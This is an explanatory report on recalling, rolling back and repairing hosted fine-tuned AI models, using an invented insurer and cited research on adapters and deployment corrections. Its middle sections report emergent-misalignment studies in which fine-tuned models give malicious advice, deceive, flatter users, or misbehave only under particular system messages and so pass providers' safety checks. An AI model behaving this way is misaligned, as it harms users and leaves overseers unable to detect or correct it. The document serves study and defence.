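# Recall, revocation and rollback of hosted customized AI models

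## How customized models are hosted and what a provider can switch off

Companies that build large AI models rent them out over the internet, and many let customers adapt a model to their own work. In a process called fine-tuning, the provider trains its general model, the base model, a little further on examples the customer supplies. The resulting customized model is a derivative of the base. A hosted derivative stays on servers that the provider or its cloud partner controls, and the customer can reach it only through an interface. The provider can therefore change, restrict or switch off the derivative long after the customer has built a business process around it.

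Suppose an insurer wants a model that sorts claims the way its adjusters do. It uploads a file of a few hundred past claims, each labeled with the right decision, picks a base model and starts a training job. According to *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's developer guide to a service it is now winding down, a job needs at least ten examples, and improvements tend to show at 50 to 100. When training finishes, the insurer receives an identifier for the new model, but the provider keeps the weights, the billions of learned numbers that determine the model's output.

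When a policyholder reports a dented door, the insurer's software puts a standing instruction (the system message) before the report and sends both to an address at the provider, along with a secret key and the name of a deployment. At Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, the customer chooses that name, and the customer's code refers to the model only by that name. The provider's servers check the key, look up which customized model the name refers to, and pass the request to a machine that already has the base model loaded. If the insurer's own weights are not yet on the graphics processor, the machine fetches them. The model processes the whole report, then generates text one fragment (token) at a time until it reaches an end marker. The provider returns the answer, and the insurer's software pays the claim or sends it to an adjuster.

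The insurer is invented, but the arrangement is common. According to Microsoft, Oracle Health used fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to run a clinical assistant. OpenAI reports that thousands of organizations have trained hundreds of thousands of models through its interface.

The provider can interrupt service at several points along that route. Rejecting the key cuts off only the insurer. If the provider deletes the deployment, its name no longer leads to a model, but the trained model stays in storage. Microsoft, for example, deletes any fine-tuned deployment that sits idle for more than 15 days, and the customer can redeploy the same model at any time. If the provider deletes the customized weights, the insurer has to train the model again. Taking the base model out of service stops everything that runs on it. Microsoft answers every request to a retired model with the error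 code "410 Gone". Claims software would then stop working unless it had a fallback, meaning another model, a rule or a person to take over.

### Base weights, adapters and the shared base

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each derivative is as large as its base. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, that meant about 350 gigabytes per customer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the base weights alone and training a small set of added weights, now usually called an adapter. For one weight matrix W, the adapted version is

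W' = W + BA

where W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small. When an input x arrives, the machine multiplies it by W and, separately, by BA, then adds the two results. B starts out as all zeros, so a derivative begins its training as an exact replica of the base. Training then changes only A and B.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, so the adapter adds 65,536, or 0.39% of the original. In general, the adapter's size is the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs, a formula that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates with these same dimensions. A model contains many such matrices, and an adapter may change only some of them. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, which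 reduced the storage for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models then need about 354 gigabytes, including the shared base, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) writes the total storage for N customers as N·Sₐ + S_b, where Sₐ is the size of an adapter and S_b is the size of the base.

Microsoft states that it fine-tunes with this method. OpenAI's developer guide mentions only an update to the model's weights, which fits either method, so an OpenAI customer may not know whether it has an adapter or a full copy.

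Sharing saves computation as well as memory. W is the same for everyone, so a machine can compute the base part of the answer for a whole batch of customers at once and then add each customer's own BA part. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes this as the standard design of recent serving systems. *Scute* (2026) reports fitting the adapters of 1,024 customers onto one graphics card in tests, using adapter types even smaller than LoRA's.

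*Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, 2025) provides the best evidence of how many adapters share a base model in production. It analyzes a week of traffic in October 2025 at a firm it calls Company X. The firm had more than a thousand adapters in service, with hundreds on each of its popular base models. On one base model, five adapters received over 70% of the requests, while each of the rest received well under 1%.

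A fault in the base affects every derivative, because they all compute the same W part. If W makes the model too ready to believe a confident claimant, the insurer's model inherits that tendency, and so do a bank's and a hospital's. An adapter may happen to counteract the tendency on the inputs it saw in training, but nobody trained it to do so. The host would have to treat hundreds of derivatives as suspect on the same day, most of them belonging to products with little traffic. The Company X figures also mean that counting affected models would give a very different estimate of the damage from counting affected requests.

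A fault in the base model also carries over to fully fine-tuned copies, because each starts from the same weights. With adapters, the host has only one base to correct or replace, but every adapter was trained against the old base and may not suit the new one. Full copies have to be corrected or replaced one at a time. The same is true of the busiest adapters if the host has merged them into dedicated copies of the base, as Jaiswal and colleagues suggest for the top five at Company X.

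### Recall, revocation, rollback, retirement and suspension

Providers and journalists use these words loosely, and the differences matter to the customer on the other end.

When someone finds a fault in a model that customers already have, a recall corrects the model or takes it out of use. Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days because it made things up. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) use this as an example of a quick shutdown, but note that hardly anyone had built anything on Galactica by then. They worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw a model once many applications depend on it.

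Revocation ends a customer's right or technical ability to run a model, and it can happen even when nothing is wrong with the model. Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025) reports that in August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude models, citing its terms of service, after discovering that OpenAI engineers were using Anthropic's coding tool to test GPT-5. An OpenAI spokesperson said this was standard benchmarking and safety work.

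In a rollback, the provider replaces the current version with an earlier one, so users always have a model to use. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The rollback took around 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A rollback is possible only if an earlier version still exists. For a customized model, that version is often a checkpoint, a saved state from some point in training, and both OpenAI and Microsoft keep only the last three checkpoints from each training job.

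Retirement is the scheduled end of a model for reasons other than a newly found fault. OpenAI gave notice on October 14, 2026 that GPT-4.1 will shut down on January 14, 2027, and its fine-tuned versions will shut down with it. On the schedule Microsoft had in place in June 2026, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models run until October 14, 2027, a year after Microsoft's retirement date for the base model. Two insurers with near-identical derivatives of the same base could therefore lose them nine months apart, depending on which company hosts them. Microsoft's gap also means that a base model can be withdrawn from sale while its weights are still running in customers' fine-tuned models. After a serious fault, the provider would have to remove the base from its servers to protect the derivatives' users, because withdrawing it from sale would leave those derivatives running.

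A suspension stops access to a model but leaves it intact so that access can be restored. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers after the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals. Its other models remained available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over what it considered a narrow weakness. The terms "recall" and "suspension" both partly fit. The government apparently acted because of an alleged fault, a way around the model's safeguards, as in a recall, but Anthropic was working to restore access, as in a suspension.

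### The five classes of deployment correction

Switching a model off is the bluntest measure a host can take. O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, sorted the alternatives into five classes, drawing on how cybersecurity teams handle incidents. They call them deployment corrections, meaning restrictions that a developer places on a model after release. The right-hand column of the table applies each class to the insurer.

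| Class | Measures in the proposal | What the insurer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block certain users or groups, or admit only those on a list | It loses access, or keeps it because it is on the list |
| Frequency limits | Cap prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications | Claims pile up at busy hours |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Shorten the text a model can take in, filter outputs, remove a capability, end fine-tuning, retract particular fine-tuned models | Long accident reports no longer fit, or its claims model alone disappears |
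| Use-case restrictions | Prohibit high-stakes uses, offer narrower models, limit access to tools | The model can no longer look up policy records |
| Shutdown | Pull the model from the market, cut the power, destroy the model, bar its return until an independent review | Every request fails |

A developer can combine these restrictions. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company caps prompts per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. Some restrictions can take effect automatically when a person would be too slow to respond, and others apply only after someone decides to use them.

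The measure closest to the insurer's situation is in the third class, under limits on fine-tuning, where the developer can stop customers from fine-tuning at all or "retract specific fine-tuned instances". With adapters, the host can retract one instance by removing a small set of weights, without affecting the hundreds of other customers on the same base. This is appropriate only if the fault lies in that customer's fine-tuning. If the fault is in the base, the host would have to retract every derivative one by one, which amounts to a slow shutdown.

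O'Brien and colleagues expect full shutdown to do the most damage downstream. It can break customers' applications and drive customers to competitors, and in some industries people could die. They therefore want developers and safety-critical customers to agree in advance on fallbacks, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, and to write the possibility of corrections into their contracts.

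The paper is an early proposal, dated September 2023, and its scenarios are invented. It addresses catastrophic risk, which is far more serious than a claims model underpaying for dented doors. It also excludes models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer has no practical means of enforcing a restriction on a copy it does not run. Hosted models can present a milder version of this problem. Where a partner also holds the weights, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's, the developer needs the partner's cooperation to withdraw a model everywhere. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to include such partners in their planning before anything goes wrong.

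### Three places where a fault can lie

The right correction depends on where the fault is: in the base model, in the customer's fine-tuning, or in the software around both.

If the base model is at fault, the provider has to correct it, roll it back or withdraw it, and tell every customer with a model built on it. The insurer can do little except fall back on something else, because more training on its own claims may hide the fault in familiar cases without removing it.

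A fault introduced by fine-tuning affects only one customer, so retracting the derivative, returning to a checkpoint or retraining on better examples would leave other customers untouched. OpenAI tests each newly fine-tuned model in 13 categories, among them hate, threats, self-harm instructions and advice on committing illicit acts, and blocks the model from deployment if too many answers fail in any one of them. None of these categories covers unfair claims handling, which is the insurer's most likely fault. If its adjusters used to distrust claims from certain neighborhoods, the training file reflects that distrust, and the derivative will probably learn it. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well. A fault can also spread to the customer's later models, because both OpenAI and Microsoft let a customer use one fine-tuned model as the starting point for the next.

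Faults in the surrounding software are easy to mistake for faults in the model. Microsoft warns that a fine-tuned model may not perform as expected unless the system message matches the one in its training data, so a programmer who tidies up the insurer's system message can worsen the results without changing the model's weights. Sharing a machine with another adapter can also slow responses. When Jaiswal and colleagues ran a rank-8 adapter alongside a rank-128 adapter, the rank-8 adapter's slowest requests waited 84% longer for a first token. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a more serious problem. Some hosts save memory by reusing stored computations across customers, and attackers can exploit these shared caches to recover other people's prompts, which for an insurer could include accident reports and medical details. Withdrawing the claims model would not protect the other customers on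 that cache, so the host has to stop sharing it.

A provider can also change the software around a model to reduce a problem temporarily when the fault is in the weights. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, which quickly reduced the flattery, and began the full rollback on Monday.

A host can narrow down the source of a fault by running the same claims through the base without the adapter, and then through the derivative with its original system message. If the base alone makes the same mistake, the base is the likely source. If the mistake disappears when the original system message is restored, the likely source is the software. A base that handles the claims well on its own may still have a flaw that shows only once an adapter is added. The host could then retract the insurer's model but leave the flaw in the base, where the next customer's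 training file could expose it again.

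## Faults that fine-tuning introduces and the checks that miss them

Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves on subjects that aren't in the training file. A customer who tests only the trained task will miss such a fault, and the provider's checks may miss it too. By early 2024, researchers had shown that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data was harmless, as Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarized. Later experiments found stranger effects and showed how much a safety score depends on the method of measurement.

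### The insecure-code experiments

In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o and the open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. They had adapted these pairs from an existing dataset, and nothing in the data marked the code as unsafe.

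The models learned to write insecure code, as intended, but they also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers asked for advice about an unwanted husband, one model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers (harmful and contrary to its developer's intentions) 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The lower figure is fairer because, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out, the original researchers picked the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers.

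The researchers used three control groups to narrow down the cause. One set of models trained on the same requests with secure answers and showed no misalignment, so neither fine-tuning nor coding alone caused the problem. Another set trained on the same insecure answers, but with users asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Those models also appeared fine, which suggested that insecure code caused misalignment only when the user had not asked for it. The third group consisted of jailbroken models, which the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the insecure-code model refused harmful requests much more often than a jailbroken one, yet did worse on several other tests, including open questions and deception. A provider that checks only whether a derivative still refuses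 dangerous requests could therefore give this model a fairly good score.

Models fine-tuned on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code. The same training file can evidently produce a faulty model from one base model and an apparently sound one from another.

### Replications and rival explanations

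A customer is unlikely to upload 6,000 samples of vulnerable code by accident, but could more plausibly upload bad advice, which has the same effect. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice that answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank". Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and a customer is also more likely to overlook them.

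In training files of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment once 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code answers, were wrong. Few customers' files contain that high a share of wrong answers. The wrong answers were also synthetic. When the team trained models on ordinary human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had started out slightly misaligned.

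Schreiber and Goldstein reran the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, and measured misalignment as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both of two training runs. Training on bad medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models they tried, so the size threshold may apply to insecure code rather than to misalignment from fine-tuning in general.

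Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment from insecure code tends to appear late in training. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese open model, the model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was still well behaved. They conclude that stopping early would avoid most cases. OpenAI's customers would struggle to do this, because OpenAI saves a checkpoint only at the end of each epoch, a full pass through the training file. Schreiber and Goldstein's run lasted one epoch, so the first saved checkpoint would have been the misaligned model.

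Researchers have offered at least three explanations for why a narrow fault spreads. Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many personas from its original training text and that training on wrong answers strengthens a bad one. They split GPT-4o's internal activity into separate features and found one that responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning that feature up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow training erodes the alignment a model already had. Erosion cannot fully explain the spread if Wang and colleagues are right, because they got about as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. The two explanations may still overlap, since OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*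 found that some other features weaken during the harmful training and that reactivating them can realign a misaligned model.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account and offer a predictor of harmful answers that a provider could compute in advance. They averaged the unmodified base model's internal activations on the training prompts, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data but not its content cut misalignment by about half. If this result holds up, a provider should choose test questions for each derivative by their closeness to the customer's training file, because a fixed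 list will miss faults that appear only on other questions.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation, a mix closer to a real customer's file than purely bad data. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system message told it to write its answer as a Python string, as in the code examples. Another model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It gave no misaligned answers about a boring road trip, but 8.7% of its answers about a boring fishing trip were misaligned. The original study's teaching data, used as a control, also caused more misalignment than it had first appeared to. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question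 came with a similar classroom note, though GPT-4o models barely did.

This is a particular problem for hosted derivatives. The insurer uses the same system message in production as in its training data, as Microsoft advises, so its daily traffic resembles that data. A general safety test does not resemble it, so a model that misbehaves mainly when the insurer's system message is present could pass.

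### What an unstable score means for a recall

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a provider can rely on a safety test of a suspect derivative. The team, at the National Research Council Canada, fine-tuned two small open models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, on two popular general-purpose datasets of 14,624 examples each, with safety-related questions removed. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, a number that controls chance elements of training, and saved the model after each of five epochs. Including a side experiment, this produced 150 checkpoints. The team tested each checkpoint on 440 unsafe requests and used the share it fulfilled as its harmfulness score.

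Every combination of model and dataset produced a model substantially more harmful than its base, although the data was benign. In the side experiment, the Meta model trained on its own answers to the same questions and its score rose far less, so the new content seems to matter more than the mechanics of training. Changing only the seed also changed the scores, in the most extreme case from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Even repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model gave different scores, because the models generated their answers with some randomness.

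Different seeds produce different models, so part of the gap between 0.73 and 0.82 may be a real difference in safety. A provider therefore can't clear the insurer's model by testing a similar one, or assume that retraining on the same file will give a model as safe as the last. Variation between tests of one model is measurement noise, so the provider should run the test several times before calling the model defective.

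The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the scoring rule. Researchers usually have a second AI model grade each answer from 0 to 100 and count anything below a cutoff, often 30, as misaligned. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, rescored one set of answers and got a misalignment rate of 26.87% when answers graded exactly 30 were excluded and 42.00% when they were included. A weighted average over the grader's possible scores gave 32.71% either way. A provider could therefore report a fault in hundreds of derivatives only because it changed how it counts answers graded exactly at the cutoff.

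Even a reliable overall rate of misalignment can hide which behaviors a customer needs to know about. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate had very different profiles. If a model that handles claims became more discriminatory, that would be a reason to stop using it to pay or refuse claims that day, while its becoming more willing to discuss dangerous chemicals might matter very little. The study compared each derivative with its own base model on the same questions, and with a control trained on the same prompts with good answers. A provider that holds the weights of both the derivative and its base could make at least the first comparison.

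Safety scores are still useful despite these problems. In both of the open models that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned, harm rose on both datasets by well more than the noise. But when a derivative scores close to the threshold, a single run is weak evidence for withdrawing a customer's model.

### The checks before deployment

OpenAI and Microsoft both run automatic checks before a customer can use a new derivative, and they arrange them differently.

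OpenAI's published check is the 13-category test described earlier, which it runs after training. Each category has its own pass threshold. If a model is blocked, OpenAI tells the customer which categories it failed, so that the customer can fix the data and train again. In a log that Fraser and colleagues reproduce from a GPT-4o mini job, OpenAI created the model at 14:45:46, began evaluating it at once, and enabled it at 14:58:56, about 13 minutes later.

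Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a guide from the GPT-4o period, describes checks before and after training. Before training, the service screens the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds too much, the job fails. After training, the service holds simulated conversations with the new model and looks for the same four kinds of harm. A model that exceeds the acceptable rate can't be deployed. Customers aren't charged if either check fails, and they can't change the thresholds. The evaluation takes place in a private workspace, and the service keeps only the final result, deployable or not deployable.

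Keeping so little protects the customer's data, but it would make a later recall harder. If Microsoft tightened a threshold next year, a stored verdict of "deployable" would not distinguish a model that had passed easily from one that had barely passed. Microsoft would have to retest every model to find out which ones met the new threshold.

There is some evidence that OpenAI's precautions help. On average, the GPT-4o mini derivatives that Fraser and colleagues trained were safer than their base model, while the open models became less safe. The researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from the test, some change in training or a filter on the answers. The derivatives still occasionally produced threats and insults that the base model had not.

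Emergent misalignment seems able to get past such checks. Code with a security hole contains no violence or hate for a data screen to catch, and Wang and colleagues warn that wrong but innocuous-looking data may go undetected. Dubiński and colleagues trained their GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's interface and could question them afterwards. In OpenAI's log, a model becomes available only after its evaluation is complete, so those models presumably passed, unless the researchers had an exemption they don't mention. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Microsoft's describes testing a derivative with the customer's own system message, the condition under which the mixed-data models behaved worst.

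OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations, but doing so may trigger its other safeguards. Partway through Fraser and colleagues' tests, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the 440 test requests were for political persuasion. They dropped those requests and continued testing.

### Retesting models already in service

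The published checks run once, when training ends. A customized model that passed in 2025 could fail a stricter test written in 2026, even if its weights had not changed. Its users would not find out unless the provider ran the new test on old models.

In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that new models fine-tuned from GPT-4.1 mini were failing the safety check. The developer retrained on an older dataset, using the same seed and settings that had previously produced a passing model, and the new model failed too. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

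The reply reads as though OpenAI considered the rejections a mistake, so it probably hadn't tightened the standard on purpose. The cause could have been a fault in the check or a change in the training process. A new training run failed the check, and the thread doesn't mention any action against the older model. Still, the same file and settings had produced both a pass and a fail, and the earlier pass may have been the only check result OpenAI had on record for a model in daily use.

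Neither company says in these guides that it retests customized models already in service. OpenAI's *Safety checks* comes closest, saying that the company runs safety checks on its models, "including all fine-tuned models". It gives no schedule, and for details it links to the description of the check at the end of training. The same guide describes continuous monitoring, in which OpenAI sorts incoming requests by risk and can cut off an organization that keeps sending dangerous ones, usually after seven days. This monitoring is meant to detect customers misusing a model, so it would not detect a claims model treating honest customers badly. It also covers only GPT-5 and later models, whereas the models OpenAI lists for supervised fine-tuning all belong to the GPT-4.1 family.

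Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published a commitment to retest customized models after training, though either may do so privately. Other hosts, such as Google and Amazon, may have different practices. The lack of a commitment will matter more at OpenAI as it winds down fine-tuning, because a check that runs only when training ends will stop altogether while existing fine-tuned models remain in service.

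Retesting looks feasible. At 13 minutes each, testing 100,000 derivatives would take about nine days with 100 tests running at a time, or about two and a half years one after another. A host could also start with the few derivatives that receive most of the traffic.

False alarms are the harder problem. Suppose a test asks 100 fresh questions in one category and fails any model that gets more than five wrong. A derivative with a true error rate of 4% is within the limit but would fail by chance about 21% of the time, while one with a true rate of 8% would pass about 18% of the time. If the host repeated the test every month, the derivative with the 4% rate would have a 94% chance of failing at least once in a year. A host that withdrew models after a single failure would eventually withdraw nearly all the borderline ones, including those within the limit.

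A failed retest should therefore lead to a larger second test, with the base model answering the same questions for comparison, before the host retracts or repairs the derivative. Removing a model should arguably also require stronger evidence than refusing it before release. Refusing a new model wastes the customer's training run, but removing the insurer's model from service leaves a claims desk without a model while policyholders wait for answers. The host has to weigh that harm against the harm of leaving the model on.

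## Repairing a customized model instead of withdrawing it

A host that has confirmed a fault in a customized model can sometimes repair the model and keep the customer's service running. It can put a filter in front of the model, return to an earlier checkpoint, retrain on a repaired base, or move the old fine-tuning onto a repaired base. No single repair works for every fault. If the fault is in the base, the host also has to find every derivative that inherited it, and its records may not list them all.

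### Filters and checkpoints

A filter is usually a second, smaller model. It checks requests before they reach the derivative, or answers before they reach the user, and blocks any it classifies as harmful. Anthropic added one to Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The host can add a filter without the customer's training data and use the same one for every derivative of a base model.

Filtering adds computation to every request. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that filters against deliberate attacks can add significant delay and aren't always robust. Filters can also block good answers. One that wrongly blocks 1% of sound claims decisions would send 100 out of every 10,000 to an adjuster.

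A filter can only block what it can recognize in a single request or answer, such as a threat in a letter to a policyholder. It would miss a claims model that pays 10% less in certain neighborhoods, because each payment looks reasonable on its own and the pattern shows only across many claims.

Returning to a checkpoint takes even less work, because the earlier model already exists, but the customer loses whatever the model learned after that checkpoint. This works for faults that appeared late in training, provided the host saved a checkpoint before they appeared. It can't remove a fault in the base model, which every checkpoint inherits, or a fault the model picked up on its first pass through the training file. The host should test the checkpoint before switching to it. OpenAI's guide describes a safety check on the finished model but doesn't mention a separate one for checkpoints.

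### Retraining on a repaired base

If the base model is at fault, the most thorough repair is to correct it and run each customer's fine-tuning again. The host needs each customer's training file and enough computing time. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates about four hours on one Nvidia A100 processor for a typical adapter, or 8,000 processor-hours for 2,000 adapters. With 100 processors, that would take a little over three days. A large host could manage this computing, but every customer would still have to test its new model.

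The training file is a bigger obstacle, because the customer or the host may have deleted it, sometimes for good reasons. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out that keeping people's labeled histories in case a model needs retraining works against data minimization, the principle of storing no more personal data than necessary. They studied adapters that a phone trains on its owner's habits, but an insurer's file of past claims raises the same problem.

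One solution is to train the new customized model to reproduce the old one's outputs, a method called distillation. The phone keeps the inputs, such as film descriptions, but not the tags the user gave them. When a new base model arrives, the old model assigns a probability to each possible tag, and a new adapter trains on the new base until its probabilities match. In tests with 19 users and 15 tags, the new models were as accurate as the old ones across three changes of model generation, and within 1.7 percentage points of models retrained on the real tags. Replacing the personal adapter with the vendor's general one lowered accuracy by 15.4 points in one upgrade and 12.1 in another.

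An insurer could do the same with old accident reports after deleting the decisions. However, the new model learns from the old model's answers, so it will probably learn any fault that appears in them. If the base model accepted confident claimants' accounts too readily, the old model will pass that fault on. Distillation is safer when the fault affects requests, such as questions about weapons, that are unlike the stored ones.

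Retraining on the original file has a similar limit, because any unfairness in the adjusters' old decisions will probably come back, however good the new base model is. The host would also have to repeat the safety test.

### Moving the old fine-tuning onto a repaired base

The host can also keep the changes that fine-tuning made and add them to the repaired base, without any training or customer data:

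new derivative = repaired base + (old derivative − old base)

Take a model with only two weights. The old base is (1.0, 2.0) and the derivative is (1.2, 1.9), so fine-tuning changed the weights by (+0.2, −0.1). The provider then repairs the base by raising the second weight, which gives (1.0, 2.3). Adding the customer's changes to the repaired base produces (1.2, 2.2).

The subtraction captures harmful changes as well as useful ones. If the +0.2 came from the adjusters' distrust of certain neighborhoods, the full +0.2 still moves to the new model. Fine-tuning can also undo the repair. If it had changed the second weight by −0.3, that weight would be 2.0 in the new derivative, the same value the provider had just corrected.

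For an adapter, the difference in the formula is the adapter itself, the product BA, so the host only has to attach the existing adapter to the repaired base.

*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested the formula on openly available models. One experiment took the changes that turned Meta's Llama 3.0 8B into a model that follows instructions and added them to the untuned Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the scores in percent.

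| Test | Llama 3.1, untuned | With Llama 3.0's tuning added | Meta's own tuned Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| School math (GSM8K) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Harder math (MATH) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |

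The transferred model did slightly better than Meta's own model on two tests but far worse on harder math. Its general knowledge fell below that of the untuned base. On both math tests it scored about the same as the tuned Llama 3.0. Math scores like these would be acceptable in a repair, where the customer mainly wants to keep what it had.

In a second experiment, closer to what a paying customer does, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on roughly 15,000 examples each in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then transferred the changes to Meta's tuned Llama 3.1. Turkish accuracy rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, matching the old customized model's score. Malagasy rose from 27.6% to 32.3%. Sinhala fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, because Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the old customized model.

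The method failed when the two bases were far apart. Lin and colleagues took five snapshots of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, from different points in its original training and fine-tuned each on 220,000 math examples. Applying the fine-tuning changes from the fourth snapshot to the fifth raised the fifth's school-math score from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning it directly. Applying the changes from the second snapshot instead cut the score to 17.3%. Fine-tuning the resulting model raised its score to 78.7%, but this requires the training data that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

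They conclude that transfer works best when no model on the straight line between the two bases' weights performs badly. A small correction to a base would probably meet that condition, but I know of no reason to assume that a replacement several months newer would.

 

Later tests on adapters are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues moved personal adapters unchanged from one version of the open model Qwen3-4B to another with the same architecture but different weights. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and 18 of the 19 users got a worse model. Xu and colleagues trained an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the base further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news in turn. The adapter performed worse on every updated base than on the original, but still better than using no adapter.

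Xu and colleagues got much better results by weighting the old adapter and the base update differently. On a task that sorts news posts by topic, accuracy rose from 35.6% with equal weights to 77.2% with the adapter multiplied by 1.9 and the update by 0.6. They then fine-tuned the adapter briefly, and report reaching the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than other methods. In a safety repair, nearly doubling the adapter would presumably amplify any fault in it, so the host should check for the fault as well as for accuracy.

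The formula also requires both bases to have the same architecture. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and its successor, Qwen3.5-2B, has 24, so the changes to the last four layers have no corresponding layers in the new model. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way to convert adapters between different architectures without data or training. Chen and colleagues tried one published conversion method between two of Microsoft's Phi models, and it performed poorly. According to *GRAFT* (2026), another method, LoRA-X, works only on adapters trained under its own constraint. This excludes most adapters that customers already have.

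### Answers that get worse after an update

A repaired model can be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly, which researchers call negative flips. Suppose the insurer's old model decided 900 of 1,000 test claims correctly and the repaired one gets 920 right. The repaired model may have fixed 70 old mistakes and made 50 new ones. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the new mistakes by all cases, which gives a negative flip rate of 5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides them by the cases the old model got right, which gives 5.6%. A host that promises customers a maximum rate has to specify which definition it uses.

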